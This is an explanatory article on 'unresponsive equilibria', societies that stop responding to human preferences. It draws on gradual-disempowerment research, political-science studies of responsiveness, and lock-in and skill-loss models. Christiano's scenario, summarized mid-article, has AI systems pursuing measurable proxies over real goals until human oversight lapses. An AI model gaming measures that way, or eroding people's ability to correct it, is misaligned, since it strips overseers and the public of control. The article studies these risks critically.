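# Stable States of Society That No Longer Respond to Human Preferences

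## The idea and the systems it concerns

An unresponsive equilibrium is a lasting state of society in which changes in what people want no longer change what they get. A country in this state could still have elections, shops and media, and some of its residents might live very comfortably. But the same laws and budgets would pass whichever party won, shops would keep stocking the same goods after customers lost interest in most of them, and the media would keep producing the same kinds of news and entertainment after audiences tired of them.

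A country in this state has lost its responsiveness, which is the degree to which outcomes would change if people's preferences changed and everything else stayed the same. The state is an equilibrium only if the country returns to it after ordinary shocks, so a bad decade that ends in reform does not count. Most of the recent writing on this possibility comes from researchers who study artificial intelligence, because AI might take over the work that has so far made people indispensable. Much of the evidence is older and comes from political economy, including research on states that depend on oil revenue, and from the study of social conventions.

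### The economy, culture and the state

A societal system is a large arrangement of people, rules and machines that produces collective outcomes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the economy, culture and the state. The economy allocates goods and services, mostly through supply and demand. Culture includes beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. The state consists of governments and their bureaucracies, courts and security forces. One could add research or law, but they overlap with these three systems, which cover most of what decides how people live.

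Buying coffee is one example of how people influence such a system. Someone in a rich city can buy a cup on almost any morning because farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas all help supply it, most of them for pay rather than for this particular customer's sake. The customer can pick another roast, or boycott a brand that treats its growers badly. Like voting and striking, these are explicit channels, or deliberate ways of steering a system. But the customer's choice has an effect only because they have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. That dependence is an implicit channel. People influence a system, even without meaning to, because it needs their work, taxes, obedience or attention to function.

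If machines come to do the customer's job more cheaply, the customer keeps the right to choose among coffees but loses the wages that paid for them. Unless the customer has other income, say from shares or the government, growers and cafés no longer have a reason to care about this person's taste. The explicit channel still exists on paper, but it no longer works because it depended on the implicit channel, which is gone.

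Kulveit and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about which controls are explicit and which are implicit. They list consumer choice among the explicit controls, but elsewhere treat everyday buying as the implicit force that drives most of the economy. A clearer division would treat the choice of what to buy as explicit and the income behind it as implicit. Either way, people now take part in the economy as both consumers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour about 60%.

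People influence the state through both kinds of channel as well. Citizens vote, and they also pay taxes, mostly without anyone forcing them. Clerks, judges and soldiers carry out the government's orders and could refuse. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, which gives those people some power over it.

People steer culture deliberately when they teach, criticise or moderate what others publish. They also influence it implicitly, because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear when that community lost out to others, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as a safeguard, though a poor one. Culture is harder to judge than the other two systems because it also shapes the preferences we would judge it by.

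### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues first published their argument in January 2025. In July Kulveit and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They use the word "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they do not claim that today's systems are just. In plain words the argument goes like this:

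1. The large systems that people live in give them roughly what they want, but nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees it.
2. People keep the systems in line through explicit and implicit channels. The implicit ones are easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without them.
3. If AI takes over human work and thinking, the systems will need people less. Both kinds of channel then weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
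4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people ever did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. A rich company can buy influence over policy and use the policy to get richer.
6. If the systems go wrong together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps the ability to keep themselves alive.

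Competition is enough to produce this outcome, even if no AI system plots against anyone. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to one that does not, and a government that relies on human soldiers and officials fears falling behind a rival that has automated their jobs.

The first two steps describe the present and the past, so historians and economists can check them. The rest is a forecast about a world in which machines can replace people in nearly every role. The argument depends most on step three, which combines a stronger claim with a weaker one. If a system no longer needs people, the implicit channel closes almost by definition. The explicit channel might stay open, because voting rights and property rights could outlast the dependence that helped to produce them. Kulveit and colleagues think these rights would erode, since a government that does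 not need its citizens faces few consequences for ignoring them, but supporting that claim requires evidence from politics.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) makes a different objection to the forecast. It argues that several gradual scenarios, including this one, assume uninterrupted technical progress and give little attention to how a society takes up technology. If the critique is right, laws, habits and organised resistance could stall the predicted process at step three of the argument.

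Kulveit and colleagues also don't fully explain why the loss of influence would be "effectively irreversible", as they call it. A system can drift far from what people want and still come back. Steps one to four give reasons to expect drift, but only step five begins to explain why nobody would correct it. That explanation needs much more than the observation that money buys policy.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

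Losing influence and becoming poor are separate misfortunes, and Kulveit and colleagues separate them by distinguishing relative from absolute disempowerment.

In relative disempowerment, people are well off but have less influence. Wages fall towards zero as a share of national income, but people live on investments, redistribution or a universal basic income and may be richer than before. A growing part of the economy serves AI operations, such as vast computing facilities built for purposes that no person chose. Human culture is in a position like that of many Indigenous cultures of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than ever but which remain marginal within the states around them. Crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

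Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and producers stop making resource-intensive goods that only people need. Some necessities could become unaffordable while entertainment in virtual worlds is almost free. Harmful ideologies no longer die out with their followers, because AI systems can carry them on. Governments write laws that nobody can follow without a machine's help and come to regard human decisions as a security risk.

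Absolute disempowerment is plainly a disaster, but relative disempowerment is harder to judge, partly because it comes in degrees. Producers will still compete for the business of a group whose share of the economy has fallen from nine tenths to one tenth. Relative disempowerment becomes an unresponsive equilibrium only at the extreme, where people's remaining share has no influence and they have no way to increase it. Their comfort would then depend on luck or the goodwill of whoever was in control.

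*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome, distinct from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over where civilisation goes. The loss counts as permanent only if people also lastingly lack any realistic means of restoring that influence. The paper puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but leaves open how influence is divided among people. This is a serious omission for the present subject, because a society that obeyed a thousand owners and ignored everyone else could score well above zero.

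### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry predates modern AI by decades. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined large technical organisations such as power utilities, railways and weapons makers. He thought that in such systems people often adjusted their goals to fit the available means, instead of choosing tools to suit their goals and judging the results against them. He called this "reverse adaptation". According to *Reframing Technocracy*, he wanted to ask "What governs?" alongside the usual "Who governs?"

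Winner described five patterns in the behaviour of large organisations. They control their markets, for example by taking over suppliers or agreeing prices in long contracts. They gain influence over the political bodies that are supposed to regulate them. When they finish their original task, they look for another, as NASA did after the Moon landings. They advertise to create the needs that they then serve. They also announce threats or shortages that call for their own expansion. In one of Winner's examples, power companies in the 1970s combined the last two patterns by spending millions on advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

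In his comparison, the car still has a driver, but the relationship between the two is "problematic". He did not think the patterns were universal. He suggested working out how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending followed each model, but did not do it, so his book offers a hypothesis with good illustrations and no measure of how common the patterns are. The organisations he described still needed workers, taxpayers and customers every day. If he was right about them, explicit channels can weaken a good deal even while people remain indispensable.

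In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a mechanism based on machine learning. He starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that can be measured quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their actual control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for raising the score. In his account, people notice the problem for a while and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand the work to systems that also pursue measurable scores.

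*What failure looks like* describes a world much of which would look fine to the people living in it. They get richer for a time, and thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind the others economically and militarily. By the end, people have lost "any real ability to influence our society's trajectory", and there may never have been a moment when everyone agreed that this was happening.

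Christiano presented this as the result of failing to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues think that solving it would not be enough, since every system could follow its instructions faithfully while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. Better engineering might fix the problem if it comes from systems optimizing for the wrong measures, but if it comes from people no longer being necessary, obedient and capable systems could bring it on faster.

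### The workshops on life after human-level AI

Since July 2025 a series of workshops has asked which stable states would be good ones after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, organised the first, according to an attendee's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Rylan Schaeffer, 2025). The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked which positive equilibria are stable, "if any", and whether future civilisations have several basins of attraction. A basin is the set of starting points from which a society moves towards the same stable state.

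The speakers disagreed. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that technological competition can push states into reducing protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a model in which citizens' welfare survives under certain conditions, such as a contest between only two states. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud found historical parallels useful but wished that the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses. He thought nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests are respected after AGI. He also worried that the event might leave outsiders thinking that experts had the situation under control.

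That is one organiser's verdict on one day, and ten of the thirteen recorded talks lasted eight minutes or less. It shows how little work exists, but it is weak evidence that no good equilibrium is possible.

The second workshop met in San Diego on December 3, 2025. According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, it would assume that advanced AI will transform society and that people will be able to control or align it, and ask what comes next. The organisers planned a third workshop for May 2026 in Berkeley, and *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* listed Christiano as a speaker on "A typical, reasonably-good future". By October the subject had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

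Five conditions might keep a society permanently unresponsive to human preferences. The state does not need its citizens, because its money and security come from elsewhere. The economy can run without them as workers or buyers. Culture shapes what people want, so few want anything different. People cannot leave the arrangement one at a time, even if most dislike it, because whoever moves first ends up worse off. And those in power, whether rulers or machines, can block changes that people have already agreed they want.

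## What it means for a system to respond to preferences

To find out whether a society has stopped responding to its people, one has to compare what happens with what would have happened if they had wanted something else. For a single outcome X, such as a new railway line, responsiveness is the difference between two probabilities:

Responsiveness = P(X if most people want X) − P(X if most people oppose X)

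The comparison holds everything else fixed. If a government builds the line with probability 0.8 when most people want it and 0.3 when most oppose it, its responsiveness is the difference, 0.5. At 1 the majority always gets its way, and at 0 its wishes make no difference. The number is negative when public support makes an outcome less likely, as when a government bans a festival because people have started to enjoy it.

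"Everything else" means the other possible causes of the outcome, such as the price of steel or the wishes of a rich donor. It does not include what people do because of their preferences. If more people want the railway, more of them will write letters, march or vote for the party that promises it. Preferences affect the outcome through these actions, so the actions must be allowed to vary.

### Satisfaction and responsiveness

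Suppose a system always delivers X, whatever people want. At first, 90% of people want X, so 90% are satisfied. Opinion then changes until only 30% want X, but the system still delivers it, and most people are dissatisfied. The system was unresponsive throughout, even when it satisfied 90% of people.

A system that followed the majority would also have satisfied 90% of people at the start. After the change, it would have dropped X and satisfied 70%. Nobody could have told the two systems apart before the change by asking people whether they were getting what they wanted.

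Political scientists usually estimate responsiveness by fitting a line through many cases. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, writes it as Policy = α + β × Preferences + error. The slope β is the estimate of responsiveness, and the intercept α indicates whether people get more or less of a policy than they want overall. The system that always delivers X has a slope of zero, whatever its intercept. However, a fitted slope measures an association, not the causal effect that the definition above requires.

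### The public as a thermostat

Preferences and policy also affect each other, which makes the cause harder to find. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien 1995) compares the public's response to spending with a thermostat's response to temperature. People have a rough idea of how much defence or welfare spending they want. When actual spending is below that level, they ask for more, and their demand for more weakens as spending rises towards it. Surveys usually record this relative preference, which is the preferred level minus the actual one.

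Wlezien tested the idea on US federal budgets from 1977 to 1991, using surveys that asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little". When defence appropriations rose by 1% after inflation, net support fell by about 2.7 points, allowing for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. For five social programmes, it fell by only about 0.18 points for each 1% rise in their combined budget. People seemed to respond to the total but, apart from welfare, hardly at all to spending on individual programmes.

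Fifteen years of data is not much, and these results cover only the public's half of the thermostat. *Dynamics of Representation* (Wlezien, 1996) takes up the other half, in which politicians should respond when preferences change. The two halves depend on each other, because politicians gain little from following a public that never notices what they do. But the public's half could keep working even if the government had stopped responding. People would ask for less defence spending after every increase, and politicians would not act on it.

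A simple correlation can miss responsiveness when policy works like a thermostat. If a government adjusted its budget every year to exactly what people wanted, net support for more spending would stay at zero, even if people's wishes and the budget both changed a great deal. A researcher who compared the demand for more spending with the increases that followed would find no relationship and might conclude that the government ignored its voters.

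The model doesn't fit every issue either. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues apply it to partisan issues, which make up most of what pollsters ask about. On matters of cultural change, they find that opinion instead follows long trends as a society's values shift.

### Who gets their way in the United States

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure responsiveness across a whole national government. It used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a particular change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens had estimated support among people with a middle income and among people at the 90th income percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. He and his assistants also recorded which powerful interest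 groups took a side, and whether the change happened within four years.

The wishes of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predict policy when tested separately, but the results change when all three are in the same model.

| Whose wishes | Estimate alone | Estimate with the other two included | Chance of adoption with low support | Chance of adoption with high support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
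| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | 16% | 47% |

The difference between the last two columns comes close to measuring responsiveness as defined. It is 0.27 for affluent citizens, 0.31 for interest groups and roughly zero for average citizens.

Gilens and Page found that average Americans often get the policies they want, because affluent Americans often want the same ones. They call this "democracy by coincidence". They also found that policy change of any kind is hard to get. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

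Some of the replies are about whether preferences are satisfied. Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even where the middle and the affluent differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens's response, *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, concluded that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns pointed out in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this comparison used about 5% of the data. Equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1% of the proposals.

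Bashir (2015) found that average citizens got their way on 47% of the 185 proposals where they and affluent citizens were on opposite sides. This is strong evidence against the popular summary of the research, that the rich nearly always win, but much weaker evidence that policymakers responded to average citizens, who preferred the status quo more often than the affluent did. A government that passed no laws would have given them their way every time they opposed a change.

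Other objections concern the estimates themselves. The preferences of average and affluent citizens correlate at 0.94 in the raw data, and at 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey error, so their effects are hard to separate. Bashir ran simulations in which average citizens had substantial influence, and the method still estimated it as near zero in more than a fifth of them. But he kept only about one in twenty of the datasets he generated, and this selection lowered the estimates. Enns's 2026 objection is better. The result depends heavily on how much of the similarity between the groups researchers attribute to survey error, and nobody knows the true amount.

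In another analysis, Gilens used only proposals where support among rich and poor differed by more than ten points. Enns shows that this method can create a false result. Proposals with more support among the affluent than among the poor tend to pass more often, for whatever reason, and by definition they also have relatively low support among the poor. Mixing them with proposals that the poor like better can therefore hide the influence of the poor, even if more support from the poor raises the chance of adoption within each set, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. When Enns allowed for the different pass rates, the estimate for the poorest tenth rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the estimate for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

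Enns concludes that these data cannot show which income group American policy follows. When he simulated a world in which only one of the groups had any influence, the corrected method still showed influence for both, so its results don't establish that policy responds to rich and poor about equally. The data do show that policy tracks the public as a whole at least as closely as it tracks business groups, though this too is only an association.

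The data are also of little use for studying billionaires. Gilens and Page defend using the 90th income percentile to represent the wealthy, citing a survey in which the views of the top 2% of earners were much closer to those of the top 10% than to the average respondent's. Enns replies that a household at the 90th percentile could be two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California.

The wider literature is just as unsettled. In *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, Elkjær and Klitgaard collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. Together, they suggest that political outcomes reflect the preferences of the rich better than those of less wealthy people, but the results vary considerably between studies and statistical models. WealthPol's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* mentions studies that found no gap, others in which the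 poor were better represented than the rich, and one in which the middle class was best represented on redistribution.

After two decades of work on one of the world's most closely studied governments, researchers still disagree about whether the median voter has any independent influence, mostly because they lack cases in which one group changes its mind while the others don't. Experiments can create such cases on a small scale, for example by varying which letters a legislator receives, and Enns recommends more such experiments. Responsiveness would be even harder to measure in a society where everyone had wanted the same thing for generations, perhaps because the system had shaped what they wanted.

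So the American evidence does not establish that the United States is unresponsive to ordinary people. Even a high estimate of responsiveness would be only limited reassurance about the future, because it would come from a time when the government still depended on its citizens' work and taxes.

### Whose preferences count

The definition refers to "most people", but measuring responsiveness to a different group gives a different number. A majority is the usual choice in a democracy, though it has well-known faults, such as giving a mild wish the same weight as a desperate one. A government can also respond perfectly to the majority while ignoring a minority for centuries. Anyone who calls a society unresponsive therefore has to specify which group it is unresponsive to.

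People also want different things at different moments. Someone may open a video app forty times a day and sincerely wish to use it less. An app that learns from every tap responds closely to the momentary wish and perhaps not at all to the considered one. Similarly, voters may later judge a government by whether their lives went well, and a sensible politician might act on how voters will judge later instead of on today's polls. Gilens and Page could not test this possibility because nobody has good data on people's underlying values. They argue that opinions are stable enough that current opinions and later judgements rarely diverge, except in cases such as a recession or a disastrous war.

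Considered wishes matter more than passing ones when judging whether a society has become lastingly unresponsive. A society may be working well if it ignores a week of anger, but not if it ignores what people still want after years of argument. This standard is dangerous because rulers like to claim that they know what people would want if they thought harder. It is safer to look at what people keep asking for when they have good information and time to change their minds.

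Future people don't have preferences yet, so a present government can only respond to guesses about what they will want, usually made by people with preferences of their own. Whether anything responds to future people's preferences once they are alive depends partly on what people build now. For example, a generation could get exactly the institutions it voted for and leave its grandchildren no way to change them.

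### Power concentration

If fifty families run a country for their own benefit, responsiveness might be 0.9 for those families and zero for everyone else. This is power concentration, in which a system responds to the preferences of only a few people. In the more extreme case, the system responds to nobody, including the richest owner and the head of government.

Someone outside the fifty families might not notice the difference, but it affects what could be done. A ruling family can change its mind, quarrel with the others or lose its nerve when crowds gather. If nobody's preferences have any effect, there is no one to persuade or overthrow. But a small group with a firm hold on power has a reason to defend the arrangement, while in a system that nobody controls, there may be no one with such a reason. Both systems are unresponsive to ordinary people, but only the one that nobody controls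 is unresponsive to everyone.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI could take states towards the second. He says the law works on persons, whom it can judge and punish. An autonomous AI system is not a legal person, and the threat of a sanction does not deter it, so in his view its power falls outside the distinction between legal and illegal. As governments build such systems into security, tax and health administration, they find it harder to withdraw them. Veitch thinks authoritarian governments are as vulnerable to this as democratic ones.

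If he is right, a dictator who automates the state in order to control it could find that it no longer responds to him either. But his argument is about legal concepts, and he does not measure how much control any government has lost. Courts can still punish the companies and officials who run the systems, and a government can switch off any system it can manage without.

### Three cases

A benevolent AI administrator might run a country with excellent hospitals and safe streets, and most people might approve of nearly everything it does. But if they came to prefer a poorer country with more wilderness, it would go on building, and they could not redirect it. This system is unresponsive however well it governs, just as the 90% satisfaction did not affect the classification in the example of X.

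If the administrator does notice new wishes and acts on them, it is responsive on those matters, even without elections, and unresponsive only on the question of who should govern. People would still have reason to worry, since they could do nothing if it stopped responding. Delegating the work does not by itself make a society unresponsive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

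Suppose a minister has signed every policy an AI has drafted, and no policy can legally take effect without that signature. This record doesn't show whether the system responds to the minister's preferences, because the minister may have agreed with every draft. The system does respond if the minister would refuse to sign a policy they disagreed with and the refusal would stop it. But the minister's preferences have no effect if they would sign anyway, whether because the drafts are too complicated to judge or because refusing would end their career.

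The system may still respond to the public, because the drafts might closely follow what voters want. In that case, the public would have influence even though the minister has none. The British monarch's formal assent to laws has long worked roughly like this. The minister's case is unresponsive to the public only if the drafts would also stay the same when voters changed their minds.

A constitution that blocks a temporary majority looks unresponsive by the simple formula. Suppose that 55% of voters want to close the opposition's newspapers, and the constitution requires a two-thirds vote in two successive parliaments. The newspapers stay open, as they would have if 55% had opposed closing them. Responsiveness on this question is zero over one year, but well above zero over ten years for larger, longer-lasting majorities, because they can have the change if they still want it after two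 elections.

This does not count as unresponsiveness, even though the constitution frustrates what most people want at the time. Slow rules can protect considered wishes from momentary ones, and they can protect the newspapers and elections through which people would later change their minds. A measurement of responsiveness therefore needs a stated period and a stated size of majority, or every safeguard will look like a failure to respond. If no majority, however large or long-lasting, could ever amend a clause, the country would be unresponsive on that subject, even if the clause was wise.

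## How a stable state differs from a temporary failure

A government that has ignored its citizens for twenty years could be stuck, or it could be one election away from reform. Its responsiveness over those years would be equally low either way. The difference appears only when something disturbs the government, such as a scandal or a wave of protest, and it either changes permanently or goes back to how it was.

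### Two meanings of equilibrium

In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing what they do alone. Suppose every restaurant in a town bribes the health inspector, and any restaurant that stops paying will lose its licence. All the owners might prefer an honest inspector, but each keeps paying.

In the study of systems that change over time, an equilibrium is a state in which a system does not change. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

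The bribery is stable in this sense if the payments start again after an honest inspector fills in for a month. But if the owners discover during that month that they can all refuse together, the bribery ends, even though no owner had a reason to stop paying alone. A state can also be stable when no one's incentives maintain it. For example, a rarely used skill fades again after every training course, even if everyone would benefit from keeping it.

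An unresponsive equilibrium is of the marble's kind, and individual incentives are only one of the things that could hold it in place.

### Basins and the way back

A bowl can have two hollows with a ridge between them, and the marble's starting point then decides where it ends up. Each side of the ridge is a basin of attraction. A simple equation with this property appears in a review of abrupt climate change by Fang, Wang and colleagues, *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025):

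dx/dt = x − x³ + φ

It can also serve as a toy model of politics. Let x be how closely a government follows its citizens' preferences, and let φ be the pressure on it, where positive φ pushes it to follow them more closely. Without pressure, the government has two stable states, responsive at x = 1 and unresponsive at x = −1. It moves to 1 if it starts above zero and to −1 if it starts below zero.

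Suppose the pressure φ slowly turns against a responsive government, perhaps because the government needs its taxpayers a little less each year. At first x falls only slightly. When φ drops below −0.385, the responsive state disappears and the government falls to the unresponsive one. Returning φ to 0 does not bring it back, and reformers have to push φ above +0.385 before it recovers. This gap between the threshold for collapse and the threshold for recovery is called hysteresis.

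Nobody has measured x or φ for a real government, so the numbers only illustrate why a government may not become as responsive as it was, even if the old conditions return.

Fang and colleagues describe three ways a system can tip from one stable state into another. Pressure can build slowly until the system tips. A random shock can tip it while the pressure stays the same. Or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up, so that it tips under pressure it would have survived with more time. For example, a parliament might adapt to automation spread over fifty years but not to the same amount in five.

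As a system slowly approaches a tipping threshold, it often takes longer to recover from small setbacks, and its ups and downs grow. In the equation, a small disturbance at x = 1 fades at a rate of 2 per unit of time, and this rate falls to zero at the threshold. These warning signs are unreliable when random shocks or fast change cause the tipping, and few societies have had enough comparable setbacks for anyone to measure a trend. Bad states can end abruptly too, as Chinese footbinding and the communist governments of Eastern Europe did.

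An absorbing state is one that a system can't leave once it has entered, like the extinction of a species. Social states are more likely to be near-absorbing, which means leaving is possible but very slow or unlikely.

### Degrees of permanence

The yearly chance of leaving a state is a simple measure of how permanent it is. If this chance is always p, half of the societies in that state will have left after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) years, the state's half-life.

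| Yearly chance of exit | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

It is hard to estimate p, the yearly chance that a state ends, from history. A century without change is only 2.7 times as likely when p is 0.01% as when it is 1%, although the state's half-life is a hundred times as long. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly points out that failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that a loss is permanent. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain what would keep preventing recovery.

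The chance of exit can also change over time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes rulers who are secure for only ten years but use them to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the yearly chance of losing power is 5% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the rulers have about a 36% chance of never losing power, even though they could lose it in any given year. By contrast, a regime with a constant 0.01% yearly chance of falling will eventually fall.

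The chance of entering a stable state matters as well. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that if this chance is the same every year, a society should eventually enter one. With a 0.1% annual chance of entry and a 1% annual chance of exit, it would spend about 9% of its time in such a state in the long run. If the chance of exit were 0.01% instead, it would spend about 91% of its time there.

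The weak point is the assumption that the chance of entering a stable state is fixed, since people could learn to avoid such states. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a society that had made all of them permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something about itself. This is true, but it might have stabilised only its ability to change course.

### Lock-in and path-dependence

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. They measure this uncertainty by the probabilities that a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations.

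They rejected the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, in which lock-in makes key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. Applying it requires specifying who is unable to change them, which is difficult if, for instance, a society consists of beings whose designers made them dislike the change. But they admit that their own definition does not distinguish someone's rash decision to freeze their current views from the settled opinion of a thoughtful society that is still open to argument.

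MacAskill considers this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he prefers to speak of "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. "Lock-in" suggests that nobody can escape, which leaves out what he regards as some of the central cases, where rulers could change society whenever they liked but never will. Defining lock-in as any lasting state doesn't work well either, because a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, or the decisive event might be which country comes to dominate the world, even if its form of government later changes a great deal. He also sees no sharp line between lock-in and weaker effects of the past.

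Neither term means the same as an unresponsive equilibrium. A society could lock in free elections and keep responding to its voters forever. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this, because in their account an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. An unresponsive equilibrium is stable against those decisions too. It also does not require path-dependence. If every possible history led to the same unresponsive state, no single event would have locked it in, but people would be just as powerless.

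*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has separate measures for people's current influence and for the probability of avoiding a permanent loss of it, and the two can differ widely. People in an occupied country may have hardly any influence but good prospects of recovering it. In a rich country where machines still carry out whatever people vote for, people may have a lot of influence now but poor prospects of keeping it, because nobody could run the country without the machines.

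### A model of skill and delegation

If people no longer know how to do the work themselves, they may be unable to take it back. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this with two equations. The idea comes from a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has lost about 87% of its ancestral genome because its host provides what the lost genes once provided.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

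dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human skill and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first equation adds learning and subtracts forgetting:

- α is the speed of learning.
- H + ε makes learning faster for people who already know something. The small number ε, set at 0.01, allows complete beginners to learn at all.
- 1 − H slows learning as people approach mastery.
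- 1 − D is the share of tasks people still do themselves, which is their only practice.
- βHD is forgetting. It is faster when people delegate more and have more skill to lose.

In the second equation, K is AI capability, measured on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when K is above H, and γ sets how strongly they react to the gap. The last term is social pressure, which grows with the average delegation rate D̄ and has strength δ. The factor D(1 − D) makes change slow when almost nobody delegates or almost everybody does.

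When K is below 1, the system has two stable states. People either have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0) or have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). Which state they reach depends on where they start.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with random variation and a 5% chance at each step that AI would be unavailable. The people started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. A small improvement in AI led to a large loss of skill. With K below 0.80, average skill ended above 0.80, but it ended at 0.594 with K at 0.85, 0.162 with K at 0.90 and 0.045 with K at 0.95.

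Forced practice increased skill. At K = 0.90, skill ended at 0.127 if AI never failed and at 0.346 if it failed a quarter of the time. Doing one task in five without AI raised skill from 0.159 to 0.305.

### How far to trust the model

The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β in four fields from a single observed decline in each. For example, students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower on unaided exams after four sessions, which gives a β of −ln(0.83)/4, or about 0.047 per session. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a model with one adjustable number can always match one observation. Some of the observations are also rough. For airline pilots, they treat a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill.

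Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and it accounts for about 95% of the variation with only three parameters. But this test used only the first equation, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. When delegation is set from outside the model, the first equation has just one stable level of skill. The good fit is therefore not evidence for two stable states or for a threshold, and they describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

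Its position is doubtful too. Without random variation, the state of full skill remains stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the drop near 0.85 to random fluctuations that push people from one basin into the other, but this can't be the whole explanation. If γ and δ are both 0.5, delegation falls only while H exceeds K by more than D. Since H can't exceed 1, delegation at K = 0.85 never falls once it passes 0.15. From the simulation's starting point, the equations reach that level within about ten steps without any randomness.

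The threshold of 0.85 depends partly on where the simulated people start. When Park and colleagues started the equations with a skill of 0.95 and 2% delegation, skill stayed close to 1 for every K below 1. Their results also conflict in places. For K = 0.90 and a 5% failure rate, they give a final skill of 0.162 in the main text and about 0.35 in the supplement.

They call the state without skill near-absorbing because, by their estimate, people would need about 2,000 steps without AI to get from zero to half of full skill. That estimate ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving their equation with α = 0.05 gives about 92 steps, less than half the length of a simulation. The real obstacle to recovery in the model is delegation. If AI is still available and better than people, people start handing over tasks again before relearning them, so a ban on AI would have to last for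 the whole recovery.

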